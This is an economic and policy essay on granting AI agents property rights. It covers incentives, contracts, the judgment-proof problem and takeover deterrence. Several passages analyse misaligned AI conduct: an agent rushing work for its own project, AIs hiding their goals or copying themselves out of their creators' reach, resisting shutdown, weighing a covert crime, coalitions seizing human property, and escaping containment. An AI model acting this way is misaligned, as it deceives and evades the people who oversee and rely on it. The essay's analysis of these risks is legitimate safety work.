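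People who keep what they earn have reason to work harder. Suppose the data company's agent can either label the 10,000 photographs carefully or rush the job and use the spare computing time for a project of its own. A share of the $6,500, payable only if the work passes inspection, would give it a reason to take care. The data company could promise such a bonus today, but it could also take the money back afterwards, and an agent that expects this has no reason to earn it. An agent that wants nothing beyond its task, however, has no reason to shirk, even without a bonus. Effort is mainly a matter between an agent and whoever it works for, human or not, but trade between agents would also benefit, because the retailer's agent would get better labels.

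Similarly, an agent with other goals may keep an invention to itself, as Orphan AI does in Fagan's example, unless it can profit from sharing it. Windfall Trust adds that owners of unfree workers often oppose new technology, as slaveholders in the American South did when it threatened to reduce the demand for labour. An AI company has less reason to do this because it can sell copies of a more inventive system, though it might suppress a discovery that helped its competitors. Ownership would also affect trade between agents, since an agent that owned its discovery could license it to another agent without asking its creator.

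Workers who can choose their jobs tend to move to where the pay is higher, which is often where they produce more. But OpenAI is unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic, however valuable the research would be. An AI without wages also has no pay to compare between jobs, so it may answer customers' questions when it could be making scientific discoveries. Copying a model can avoid part of this loss, because one copy can answer questions while another does research, as long as there is enough computing power for both.

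This mechanism applies to work for humans and for other agents, and it depends least on agents being misaligned. Salib and Goldstein point out that even perfectly aligned and benevolent AIs would benefit from prices that show where scarce resources are most useful. But an agent can respond to prices while spending its principal's money, so it may not need any of its own.

Agents with property could also be held accountable in both kinds of trade. If the data company's agent had $10,000 of its own, the retailer could sue it directly over bad labels, and a court could match the penalty to the size of the breach. This would add little to a sale between two known companies, because the tool approach already makes the data company pay. It would help more with an agent that has no traceable owner, but as with the shopkeeping agent, the threat of losing its money would deter it only if it wanted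 the money.

### Evidence from serfs and planned economies

Windfall Trust relies on three historical comparisons. It cites the economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that the end of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and total output by nearly 18%. It also cites János Kornai, who found that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. Lastly, it reports that after collectivisation, the 3% or so of Soviet farmland still in private hands produced 40% to 60% of the country's food.

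The Soviet figures imply that private land yielded roughly 20 to 50 times as much food per hectare as collective land. Harder work is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Families may have grown vegetables and kept animals while the collective farms grew grain, and may have used the collectives' feed or fertiliser. The German comparison has a similar weakness, because the two countries also differed in equipment, management and prices. The Russian case is more relevant to the argument because it concerns workers who became free, but emancipation also changed how peasants held land.

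Even a reliable estimate for people might not apply to software. Serfs wanted food, rest and a better life for their children, and landlords couldn't train them to stop wanting these things. An AI's creator shapes what the AI wants, and can test many versions and copy the one that works hardest without pay. The comparison with serfs becomes more convincing if training leaves the AI with goals that its creator can't find or remove. Windfall Trust cites systems that lie about their actions, resist shutdown or hide what they can do. It also argues that surveillance and punishment would be harder and more expensive with AIs than with people, which would make coercion a poor substitute for wages.

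Nobody seems to have tested whether agents work better when they can keep their earnings. Researchers could train agents to value some harmless goal, give them a long and tedious job, and let half of them spend part of the proceeds on that goal. If the other half worked just as well, the comparison with serfdom would be much weaker for that kind of agent.

### Fear of being next

Salib and Goldstein's safety argument works only while AIs want something from humans. Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers a different argument that would apply even if humans did no useful work and lived off their investments. The other 49 states could amend the constitution and take all the property in Alaska that the federal government doesn't already own, worth about $1 trillion, and Alaskans couldn't stop them by force. Assadi thinks they don't, mainly because everyone else would wonder who was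 next. People who expect to lose their property work and invest less, so even those who gained from the seizure would find less to buy.

AIs that owned property would have the same reason for restraint. Suppose there are several generations of AIs, and the newest seize everything humans own because humans no longer produce anything. The older AIs can see that they too will become obsolete. In Daniel Filan's AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi suggests that the older AIs might go on a kind of general strike, or at least demand higher pay.

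This would deter the newest AIs only if they stood to lose more from reduced trade than they would gain from the seized property. Suppose they gain 8 a year from trading with older AIs, and a seizure would frighten away half of that trade. They would then lose 4 a year, so seizing human property would be worthwhile if it yielded 5 a year but not if it yielded 3. By this reasoning, humans are safer when they own only a small part of the economy.

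The argument requires many AIs that need one another, because a single AI that could do everything itself would have no trading partners to frighten. It also requires progress gradual enough for AIs to spend years accumulating property within the human system before they could do without humans. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve themselves without more chips, at 5–10%, partly on the view that a shortage of chips and new data would slow this process.

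Human property is also protected only if AIs can't coordinate perfectly. If all AIs could bind themselves to take human property and then stop, none would have to fear being next. Assadi doubts that they could. Sharing a neural network's weights doesn't make its intentions easy to read, and an AI that two sides built together to enforce a treaty might contain a hidden back door. Better contracts between AIs would therefore weaken the protection for humans, because enforcement that helps two agents trade a dataset could also help a coalition of agents divide up human property and keep their promises to one another.

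History doesn't settle how much protection a shared property system offers. Europeans took everything from the Tasmanians in the nineteenth century, but the two groups had never shared a legal system. The Cherokee had made treaties with the United States and taken up more modern farming, and the Jackson administration removed them from their land anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake that hurt the United States by making other tribes less willing to negotiate, but an AI could make the same mistake.

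Filan also objected that people kill pigs without worrying that more capable AIs might one day follow their example. Assadi replied that pigs have never belonged to a system of mutual rights. Assadi added that most people haven't thought about how AIs might treat humans, whereas AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. Assadi put the risk of human extinction or something similar at roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

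Assadi's argument is largely about relations between AIs, since humans benefit from the AIs' wish to protect their property from one another. Property rights could also make trade between agents cheaper, because an agent that feels secure can spend less on guarding what it has. But Assadi agreed with Filan that there would be much less reason for property rights if humans could guarantee alignment forever, even if those rights still made it easier for AIs to deal with one another.

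### Less reason to hide

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett considers AIs that have their own goals but are too weak to take over. Their creators can modify or delete them at any time, so they have reason to pretend to share their creators' goals, or to copy themselves to computers outside the company. If they could own property, they could pursue their goals openly. For example, an AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and buy them. Barnett would combine property rights with controls on AIs, and expects people to lose little by granting the rights if AIs are aligned with people, because those AIs could donate their income.

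A commenter on Barnett's post replied that an AI will look for ways around any rule that keeps it from getting more of what it wants. An AI that wants paperclips can get more of them by owning property, but it might get even more by secretly starting a pandemic. The commenter imagines an AI that could double its net worth if certain people died and has a 40% chance of getting caught.

Suppose the AI has $1 million and would lose everything if caught. The crime would leave it with $1.2 million on average, so if it cares only about the expected number of paperclips, it goes ahead. Deterring it would require either a chance of detection above 50% or a punishment that costs it more than its present wealth, for instance by ending its future earnings.

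Barnett answered that people with very different values mostly live in peace when their institutions reward it, and that most misaligned AIs of roughly human ability would do better by trading than by breaking the law. The commenter thought this underestimates how much most humans simply want to fit in. An AI that can own property may no longer have a reason to hide its goals, but it would still have a reason to hide any crime it commits to pursue them.

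### If agents end up owning nearly everything

In a discussion of *AI rights for human safety* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that AIs could work day and night and reinvest what they earned, so they might soon own most of the economy. The reply mentioned work that humans might still sell, and what economists call cost disease: as machines make goods cheaper, a growing share of spending can go to services that still depend on people. Assadi accepts that AIs will control most property regardless of the law, unless nobody builds them.

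Like Arbel and colleagues, Windfall Trust would tax large fortunes and redistribute the money, which again assumes that voters keep enough power to do so. It also argues that faster growth would eventually make up for what AIs consumed. If AIs consumed half of output, humans would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. This would take about 72 years if ownership by AIs raised annual growth from 3% to 4%, and less than 11 if it raised growth to 10%. A one-time gain of 18%, like the one Windfall Trust reports for Russia, would benefit humans only if AIs consumed less than about 15% of output.

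### If human labour loses its value

Salib and Goldstein answer this objection with comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant needs a full hour. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers. It could do the job better itself, but it has more valuable uses for its chips.

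But if the lawyer could finish the return in ten minutes, she would pay at most $167 for it, and the accountant would have to charge less or lose the work. Comparative advantage can make a trade possible without ensuring that it pays a human enough to live on.

Salib and Goldstein recognise a related limit. If AIs are short of energy rather than chips, humans use up what AIs want most. An AI would then have reason to take the energy and let humans starve. Humans could still be protected for the reasons Assadi gives, but only if there were many AIs that had developed within the human property system and couldn't coordinate perfectly.

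### Who would pay to build them

A company may not want to spend $1 billion training an AI that can resign and keep its wages. Filan has asked whether the proposal is really a way to pause AI development. Windfall Trust and Assadi suggest that creators could receive a share of what their AIs earn. With a 10% share, an AI that cost $1 billion to train would have to earn $10 billion after running costs for its creator to break even. With a 50% share, $2 billion would be enough, but the AI would have less reason to work hard. Assadi adds that creators could train AIs to want to hand over their wages, so the law would mainly discourage companies from building AIs they didn't know how to align.

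### When agents can ignore the law

Salib and Goldstein argue that changing the law would change how millions of people treat AIs, because courts, police and company managers follow it. They are replying to some scholars of international relations, who argue that law has little effect on parties with no authority above them. Salib and Goldstein accept that legal rights would make no difference to an AI that could defeat humans easily and needed nothing from them. Owning property could help a weaker AI reach that point, a danger that a rich A-corp also poses.

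Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to disclose how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. AIs would have no right to reproduce freely or to keep their activities private. Fines and bans from certain kinds of trade could enforce the duties, because AIs would have something to lose. Humans could also prepare deterrents to an attack, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips.

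Salib and Goldstein conclude that ownership would probably reduce the danger overall, but this depends largely on how well companies can contain capable AIs. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights is almost certain to attack, so rights can't make a conflict more likely, though they could make a later one worse. But if a company could safely contain such an AI by monitoring it and limiting its access to money and computers, giving it property might create a new danger. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI held back only by a lack of resources could probably get them anyway, by persuading people to help or by copying itself across the internet.

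Peace wouldn't guarantee humans a good bargain. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40%. But if AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% and humans only 8%. Both sides would then prefer a deal that left humans with 9% to war.

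## Which benefits remain if aligned agents own nothing

The economic case for letting AIs own property assumes that they have goals of their own. A labelling agent might instead be loyal to the data company that uses it, want nothing for itself and have no legal claim to anything. Most of what keeps the cost of its deals low would remain, because it comes from the company's property rather than the agent's. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the separate benefits, so the table below is inferred from the theory.

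| Benefit | Why the principal needs property | What property of the agent's own would add |
|---|---|---|
| Clear title | The agent must have something it may sell | Nothing, if its authority to sell is clear |
| Commitment | A court or an escrow must have something to take | A second fund to collect from |
| Effort | People invest more in a business they own | A reason to work, but only for an agent that would otherwise slack |
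| Innovation | Someone has to recover the cost of research | A reason to disclose inventions, but only for an agent that would otherwise hide them |
| Price signals | Prices come from owners who buy and sell | Nothing, if the agent sees the prices and can spend its principal's money |
| Accountability | Damages come out of the principal's assets | Someone to sue when nobody can find a principal |

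A retailer that orders photographs from a data company wants to know that the company owns them and that a court could make the company deliver them. The retailer doesn't care whether the agent that agreed to the deal could own anything.

For effort and innovation, the answer depends on whom the agent is loyal to. If the labelling agent is aligned with the data company and finds a faster method, it reports the method to the data company. If it is aligned with its creator instead, it may report the method to the creator, which could sell it to the data company's competitors. Paying the agent a wage wouldn't prevent this, since the agent isn't withholding the method to get paid. The data company needs a contract with the creator specifying who gets such discoveries.

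Price signals are more disputed. Windfall Trust argues that an AI will often know better than any human how it could be most productive. But a loyal agent would tell its owner what it knows, and the owner can see what customers pay. Loyalty doesn't help when a creator refuses to let its best model work on a rival's research, because the model would comply with the refusal.

### The dataset under four arrangements

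The made-to-order dataset, which costs 50 to produce and is worth 80 to its only user, illustrates when a contract is still necessary. Suppose first that one company owns both the agent that makes the dataset and the agent that will use it. The company gains 30, and its agents need no contract because any payment between them stays within the company.

Common ownership solves the hold-up problem only if the agents pursue the owner's total surplus, and Hadfield and Koh point out that developers usually train agents for narrower goals. If the company rewards each agent for its own department's surplus, the agent that uses the dataset will offer 40 once the dataset exists. The agent that makes it will expect this, so the hold-up problem will return within the company.

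If two companies own the agents and each agent is loyal to its own company, the hold-up problem returns, and loyalty may make it worse. A human buyer might pay the promised 65 to avoid embarrassment, but an agent that cares only about its company's money pays 40 unless breaking the promise would cost the company more later. If the price of 65 is enforceable, the dataset gets made, and the joint gain is 30 minus the cost of writing and enforcing the contract. The contract binds the two companies, so neither agent has to own anything.

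In the third arrangement, the agents still belong to two companies, but both want the highest combined gain and believe each other's reports. The buyer's agent reports a value of 80, and the seller's agent compares this with its cost of 50 and makes the dataset without a contract. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result that private information can block a worthwhile trade would not apply to these agents, because neither gains by misstating a value. The companies may still want a contract to settle who pays. Without one, the seller's company could lose 50 and would soon stop using an agent that gives its work away.

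Agents need both a shared goal and enough confidence that they share it. Suppose the seller's agent believes with probability q that the buyer's agent shares its goal. If the buyer's agent doesn't, it will report a value of 80 for a dataset worth only 20. Making the dataset produces a gain of 30 with probability q and a loss of 30 with probability 1 − q, so the seller's agent should make it only if q is above one half.

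Finally, suppose the two companies have an enforceable contract, but the seller's agent is partly misaligned. It can rush the job and use the spare computing time for a project of its own that it values at 4. A rushed dataset is worth 60 instead of 80, so the joint gain falls from 30 to 10. Watching the agent closely enough to prevent this costs 15, which leaves a joint gain of 15.

The company could instead pay the agent a bonus b if the work passes an inspection. If the inspection catches rushed work with probability p and always passes careful work, the agent is careful when

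b ≥ 4/p.

If the inspection catches half of rushed work, the bonus has to be 8. If the inspection costs 2, the total is 10 and the companies keep a gain of 20, which is better than they would do with close monitoring. If the inspection catches only a quarter of rushed work, the bonus has to be 16 and the total is 18, so close monitoring is cheaper. Paying the agent is worthwhile only when the bonus and inspection together cost less than close monitoring and less than the damage from rushed work.

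| Arrangement | Contract needed to get the dataset made? | Joint gain to the owners |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, agents loyal to it | No | 30 |
| Two owners, each agent loyal to its own | Yes, between the owners | 0 without it, 30 minus its cost with it |
| Two owners, agents share a goal and believe each other | No, though the owners may want one to divide the gain | 30 |
| Two owners with a free contract, seller's agent partly misaligned | Yes, and perhaps a bonus for the agent | 10 if it rushes, 15 with close monitoring, 20 with a bonus when p is one half |

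The bonus works only if the agent expects to keep it, and a right to own property would make that expectation reasonable. This is the only one of the four arrangements where such a right adds anything. Even here, the company can try to remove the unwanted goal instead. If extra training costs 100,000 and copies of the agent go on to make 20,000 datasets, training costs 5 per dataset, half as much as the bonus and inspection. An employer can't spread the cost of a human worker's loyalty over thousands of copies. Paying agents therefore makes most sense when they have goals that nobody knows how to train away.

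Loyal agents still need some checking because they make mistakes. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Zhong in which a decision passes through a chain of checkers, each of whom may correct an error or introduce a new one. When there are only two options, the checkers with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should go last. At present, people should probably go last, but the order could reverse. AIs may be better than people at checking other agents for disloyalty, since agents can collude in ways that humans don't notice, but the checking agent must then be trustworthy too.

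### How large a firm of loyal agents could grow

If one owner can do without contracts, the buyer and seller of the dataset have a reason to merge, and so do their suppliers. In 1933 the economist Frank Knight observed that the chance of monopoly profit tempts every firm to keep growing. Later economists explained why firms stop growing, and Hadfield and Koh note that many of the reasons have to do with human workers, who can pass on only part of what they know and mostly would rather not work. Agents exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can ostensibly give them goals that rule out shirking. If so, the firm doesn't need to monitor them or enforce anything against them.

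Hadfield and Koh also doubt that designers can be sure what goals an agent has. If designers do succeed in aligning agents, the size of firms will depend on other things, including scale and scope. Agents generate training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents, so the firm that produces most may also improve fastest. An agent that is good at one trade may also be good at the next. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs push an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few that operate in a wide range of industries. Agents may also speed up research and open markets that don't exist yet. It is unclear whether customers would suffer, because a large firm need not have much power over prices.

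Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, use Grossman and Hart's theory of ownership to work out when a headquarters should own everything. In their model, two local managers and a headquarters each put in effort that no contract can cover. When headquarters directs the assets together, a manager's extra effort produces λ times as much as it does with one asset. A manager who works alone produces a share α of what the same effort produces with headquarters and one asset. Central ownership is certain to be better if

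λ > 1 + 3α.

Let α be the share of the joint result that a manager can achieve alone, and λ the factor by which coordination multiplies the return on effort. If α is 20%, central ownership is clearly better once λ exceeds 1.6, and it may also be better below that level. When headquarters can keep track of only K of N assets, the threshold is (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). For ten cafés and an α of 20%, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can keep track of five of them and about 1.24 if it can keep track of all ten.

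The term in α is there because managers who own their café can keep it if they leave, and so put more into it. A loyal AI manager would put in the same effort without owning the café, so α would drop out and the only obstacle left would be how much headquarters can process. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect larger firms because AI turns local knowledge into data that headquarters can use and lets headquarters handle more of it, but they don't conclude that α drops out.

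They point to early signs of centralisation, some of which predate language models. In the 1980s, the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. The share of private-equity buyouts that added a company to one the investor already owned rose from 43% in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020, though cheap credit and weak competition policy could also explain that rise.

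Agents also make it cheaper for firms to buy from outside. *Going Headless?* (2026) considers companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Customers bought the whole bundle because connecting parts from separate suppliers took too much work. Agents can now do much of that work, so customers will pay less for any part of the bundle that an agent can easily assemble. Coase's rule compares the cost of organising a task inside the firm with the cost of contracting for it, and both are falling. If agents cut the first from 10 to 2 and the second from 12 to 1, the firm should stop doing the task itself.

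Two other papers suggest more factors that may decide the matter. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds how quickly knowledge goes out of date. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that agents make markets cheaper to use but asks who will defend an output when one company runs the agent, another coordinates it and a third relies on the result. A hospital might therefore keep a task in-house even if buying it were cheaper.

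### Can one owner do without prices?

In the first arrangement, the common owner knew that the dataset cost 50 and was worth 80. Suppose making it takes 10 hours on the company's processors, and the company counted each hour at 5 because that was last year's rental price. If another of its agents could now use those hours for work worth 9 an hour, the dataset really costs 90. The company then loses 10 by making it, even though all its agents are loyal and nobody has broken a promise.

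Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the central problem of any economy is that the knowledge needed to use resources well is scattered. Each person knows something about their own time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room in its hold. Much of this knowledge never reaches a central office, because statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter at the time. So the "man on the spot" has to decide, but he also needs to know how badly others want what he is using.

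People can learn from prices that a good has become scarcer. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, perhaps because a mine has closed or because someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, so tin users use less and makers of substitutes produce more, and hardly any of them need to know why tin became scarcer.

Loyal agents still face this problem. Hayek wrote that even a single mind in control of everything would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it was worth elsewhere in the plan. Otherwise it would have to rethink the whole plan at every small change. A common owner therefore still needs these numbers, even though its agents needn't pay each other. In the example, the agent making the dataset needs to see that an hour now counts as 9.

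Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, study how to divide items among agents who each know only how much they themselves value each possible division. They prove that any procedure certain to find the most valuable division must also reveal supporting prices, at which each agent, choosing whatever is best for itself, would pick its part of that division. The result holds even if every agent follows instructions and reports truthfully, so the need for prices does not depend on agents being selfish.

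The prices can be far more complicated than those in a shop, because they may differ between agents and a bundle may cost more or less than its parts. To divide 30 different items between two agents, loyal or selfish, the procedure may have to reveal a price for each of the 2³⁰ − 1 possible bundles, more than a billion numbers. If the items are identical, like hours on the same type of processor, a handful of messages is enough to get very close to the best result. One owner could therefore manage its computing time quite easily, but would have to settle for a rough division of, say, 30 different datasets whose value depends on how they are combined.

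AI weakens part of Hayek's argument. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that sales data now give a retailer's headquarters much of what only the local shopkeeper used to know, including which customers want peppermint ice cream. But they also note that some situations are too rare to appear in the data, and some decisions can't wait for an answer. A signal takes roughly 4 to 21 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to act by itself. They add that contracts between machines will have gaps too, so scattered agents may need residual control rights for cases that nobody foresaw. A loyal agent, though, needs only permission to act, because it has no reason to mind if the owner takes back control once the work is done. A human manager may want ownership as protection against that.

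A firm can often base its internal prices on market prices, such as the rent for an hour of computing time. A firm that owned all the processors would have no market price to copy. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig recount a similar objection to socialism from the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that without private owners of the means of production, there are no genuine prices for capital goods. Losing outside prices may be a reason for a firm of loyal agents to stop growing before it has bought every other firm, though better computation would make those prices less important.

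Researchers have begun to compare internal markets with central planning for groups of language models. *ZEBRA* (2026) describes a central controller that divides one budget among the stages of a job. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), specialised agents bid for each step instead, and they succeeded at more tasks than a central coordinator did. The paper considers a market of perfect clones, in which competition would remove all profit and agents would have no reason to bid. In its experiments, competition was imperfect enough to keep bidding profitable. Loyal agents that own nothing wouldn't need a profit to bid, since their owner could tell them to bid what the work would cost.

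Honest bids can still be wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that language models often overestimate what they can do, and recommends combining each bid with the agent's past success on similar tasks. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) correct for overconfidence before auctioning the steps of a reasoning problem to models and tools. Across five main benchmarks, their method did as well as or better than using one model or routing tasks in other ways. *MarketBench* (2026) examines whether agents can estimate their own costs and chances of success at all. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research in which groups of agents often did no better than one strong agent with good tools. A single agent that keeps these estimates in its own working notes may therefore sometimes work better than an internal market.

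### Administrators, not owners

If loyal agents gain nothing by owning property, the simplest rule is to let them only manage it, as a trustee does. The money belongs to a human, and the agent must spend it as that human would want or in that human's interest.

This rule has a further justification when agents are aligned with people in general. Such an agent would want $100 of its own to go to whoever needed it most, but it would know that its picture of human needs is imperfect, so it would probably give the money to whichever body judged those needs best. If AIs had become the better judges, that body would consist of AIs. Other agents aligned in the same way would do the same, and their earnings would collect in a fund for the public good. The fund would do much of what a government does, but nobody would have elected it. It might spend the money well if the alignment were good and lasted.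 Until people are confident of that, they can keep the fund from growing by not letting agents own anything.

Companies make a rule against AI ownership easy to get around. Even if the law barred AIs from holding shares and serving as directors, three people could found a charity, staff it with agents and tell them to do as much good as they can. Humans would formally control the charity, and a duty to follow the founders' wishes would change nothing, because the agents would already be doing what the founders want. Forbidding charities to use AI would prevent this but would do a lot of harm to ordinary charities, and there is no obvious rule that would stop this kind of charity without affecting the others.

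Agents aligned with people in general may also leave their jobs. An agent that labels photographs of jackets for a data company could do more good by labelling medical scans at a clinic that can't afford help. An agent aligned with its principal instead would stay. The company could forbid its agent to leave, but a clever agent with a strong wish to help might look for loopholes. The company could also try to build an agent so specialised that labelling jackets is the most good it can do, but that would work only until somebody adapted the agent to label scans.

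An agent would have to own money to buy its freedom by repaying what it cost, but it could benefit from a salary without owning anything if the pay went straight to a charity. Suppose a day of labelling jackets does good worth 20, a day at the clinic does good worth 50, and a charity turns each dollar into good worth 2. If the charity receives the agent's pay, any salary above $15 a day makes staying at the data company the better choice. The company could sign a contract to pay the charity that salary for every day the agent works, and the charity could sue if the company stopped paying.

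### Wages that come back

Assadi reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that letting AIs own their earnings would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. If AIs could demand wages, a company would recover its training costs only from AIs that chose to hand their wages over, and only aligned AIs would do that.

Suppose an AI costs $1 billion to train and earns $2 billion after running costs. If it hands over 40% of its earnings, its creator loses $200 million. If it hands over 60%, the creator makes $200 million. The creator would therefore pay up to $400 million for training that raises the share from 40% to 60%. Under present law, the creator takes the whole $2 billion whatever the AI's goals are, as long as the AI does the work, so the creator earns nothing from correcting goals that don't affect the work.

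In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that companies already have a strong reason to align their AIs, because a rebellion would be a disaster for them too. Assadi replied that each company bears only part of that risk. After Nat Turner's slave rebellion in Virginia, someone in the state legislature compared slaveholding to keeping tigers, which may be profitable for the owner but is dangerous for the neighbours. By contrast, the wages an aligned AI returns go entirely to the company that aligned it.

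Filan's harder objection is that a company that can make an AI give away its wages can presumably make it do anything else the company wants, so property rights hardly seem necessary. Assadi answers that AIs' values will drift as developers build and copy successive generations. The first AIs might be loyal and later ones not, and property rights would already be in place by the time that happened.

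The incentive is real, but training would favour AIs that send money to their creators, which is narrower than alignment in general. An agent could send more by overcharging retailers, for example. A returned wage is better evidence of alignment than a promise, since the AI gives up money it could have used. But an AI that expected to be much more powerful in ten years might treat the payments as an investment. Filan made the related point that stories about deceptive AIs become more plausible once AIs can stay coherent over months of work.

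Paying agents wages would change little about trade between them if they returned the money. An agent that returns its wages every day is legally an owner, but it holds hardly anything that a trading partner could collect.

### When nobody can verify alignment

Loyal agents save the cost of contracts only if others know that they are loyal. Hadfield and Koh write that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". They mention a language model that researchers trained to write code with security flaws. The model also began advising people who complained about their marriage to hire an assassin. So an agent's good record at one task is limited evidence about what it will do at another.

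A trading partner knows even less about the agent than the principal does, because it sees neither the agent's training nor its instructions. Showing the partner the agent's weights wouldn't reveal the agent's goals, and the principal can change the instructions after the partner has checked them.

The seller of the dataset can respond by putting a price on the risk. Suppose 90% of buyers' agents keep their word and 10% pay only 40 once the dataset exists, and the seller can't tell them apart. To receive 65 on average, it has to charge a price P such that

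0.9P + 0.1 × 40 = 65,

which gives about 67.8. A buyer whose agent always keeps its word pays 2.8 extra because of other people's agents. It would gladly sign an enforceable contract at 65 if the contract cost it less than 2.8. The contract is valuable to this buyer even though its own agent would never have broken the promise.

If fewer agents are reliable, the deal can fail. No honest buyer will promise more than 80, so the seller can expect at most 80q + 40(1 − q), where q is the share of agents that keep their word. This covers the cost of 50 only if q is at least a quarter. Below that, the seller won't make the dataset without an enforceable contract, even if this buyer's agent is loyal. A reliable test of alignment would work as well as the contract, and the cheaper of the two would be the better choice.

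The risk is greater when many agents run on the same model. Hadfield and Koh warn that copies tend to make the same mistakes, so the errors don't average out. They note that automated trading probably worsened the "flash crash" of 2010, which wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. Suppose a seller makes datasets for 100 buyers at a promised price of 65 each, and each buyer's agent has a 10% chance of paying only 40. If the agents are independent, the seller loses about 250 in total and can plan for it. If they share one model with a hidden flaw, the seller has a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 2,500. The average loss is the same, but the seller's profit at full payment is only 1,500, so losing 2,500 could bankrupt it. Enforceable contracts with the 100 companies behind the agents would protect the seller if those companies could pay.

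## How an agent with no assets can be held to a promise

A contract with the company behind an agent protects the other side only if that company can pay. An entrepreneur with very little money can have an AI agent make large promises to hundreds of customers, and the agent has no assets to cover what the entrepreneur can't pay. Under US law an AI wallet can't own property or owe a debt (PYMNTS, *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, 2026), so damages have to come from a person or a company.

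People are judgment-proof when they can't pay everything a court orders them to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that such people take too little care and take up risky activities they would avoid if they had to bear the full cost. Someone with $30,000 who causes a $100,000 loss can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent that loss than one of $30,000. One of Shavell's examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

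The same problem arises when someone breaks a contract on purpose. Suppose an entrepreneur has an agent run a small data company that has only 10 in assets. The agent has promised a retailer a dataset in time for a product launch, but selling the computing time for that job to someone else would leave the company 20 better off. Missing the launch would cost the retailer 100. If the agent breaks the promise, the company gains 20 and loses the 10 that a court can collect. The retailer ends up 90 worse off, so the two sides together lose 80. The threat of damages doesn't deter the breach, and raising them from 100 to 1,000 would make no difference.

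Preventing this breach takes less money than the 100 needed for full compensation. The company does better by keeping its promise if the amount a court can collect, multiplied by the chance of collecting it, is more than 20. That amount is a little over 20 if collection is certain, and a little over 40 if the retailer succeeds only half the time.

Carelessness needs a separate calculation. Suppose the entrepreneur can review the agent's work for 1, which lowers the chance of a failed delivery from 5% to 2%. The review reduces the average loss by 3, so it is worth doing. But a company with only 10 at stake saves 0.3 from the review, and would need more than 33 at stake for the review to pay for itself.

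Shavell found that a negligence rule, under which a careful party owes nothing, gives people with few assets a stronger reason to take care. If the company owed damages only when it had skipped the review, doing the review would eliminate its 5% risk of having to pay, so having more than 20 at stake would be enough reason to do it. The retailer could agree to such a rule in the contract, but it would then bear the loss whenever a delivery failed despite the review.

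### Four ways to put money behind a promise

The retailer could ask for the entrepreneur's personal liability, a larger fund in the company, a bond or an insurance policy.

| Remedy | Who pays the retailer | Who has reason to prevent a breach | What it adds to the cost of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's full liability | The entrepreneur, from everything they own | The entrepreneur, and an agent loyal to them | Watching the agent and checking the entrepreneur's finances |
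| Set-aside budget | The fund, up to its balance | The entrepreneur, up to that balance, and an agent that needs the money for its task | Keeping the fund separate and proving what is in it |
| Bond or deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Whoever put up the money | Lost interest and the holder's fee |
| Insurance | The insurer, up to the policy's limit | The insurer, and the entrepreneur if care lowers the premium | The insurer's expenses and profit |

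Only part of an insurance premium is a transaction cost. If a policy costs 3 and pays out 2 on average, the 2 covers losses that somebody would have borne anyway, so the policy adds 1 to the cost of the deal.

### When the principal has to pay

Suppose the retailer can collect the full 100 from the entrepreneur's savings. Even with no money of its own, an agent loyal to the entrepreneur then compares the gain of 20 from breaking the promise with a possible loss of 100, and keeps the promise if it thinks the retailer has more than a 20% chance of collecting.

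But the agent has to foresee the penalty. If it thinks the chance of a penalty is only 10%, it expects to lose 10 and breaks the promise. It also breaks the promise if it doesn't know about the launch and puts the retailer's loss at 15. The entrepreneur can easily reduce this risk by telling the agent what a late delivery would cost.

A partly misaligned agent may break the promise even if it predicts the penalty correctly. Suppose it wants to use the computing time for its own project, which it values at 20, and gives the entrepreneur's losses a tenth of the weight the entrepreneur does. If the entrepreneur has to pay damages of 100, that counts as only 10 to the agent, less than the value of its project. The penalty can still work by giving the entrepreneur a reason to monitor the agent. If the agent would break one promise in ten, and a check costing 5 would prevent this, the check saves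 the entrepreneur 10 on average. If the damages were only 10, the check would save 1 on average, and the entrepreneur wouldn't pay for it.

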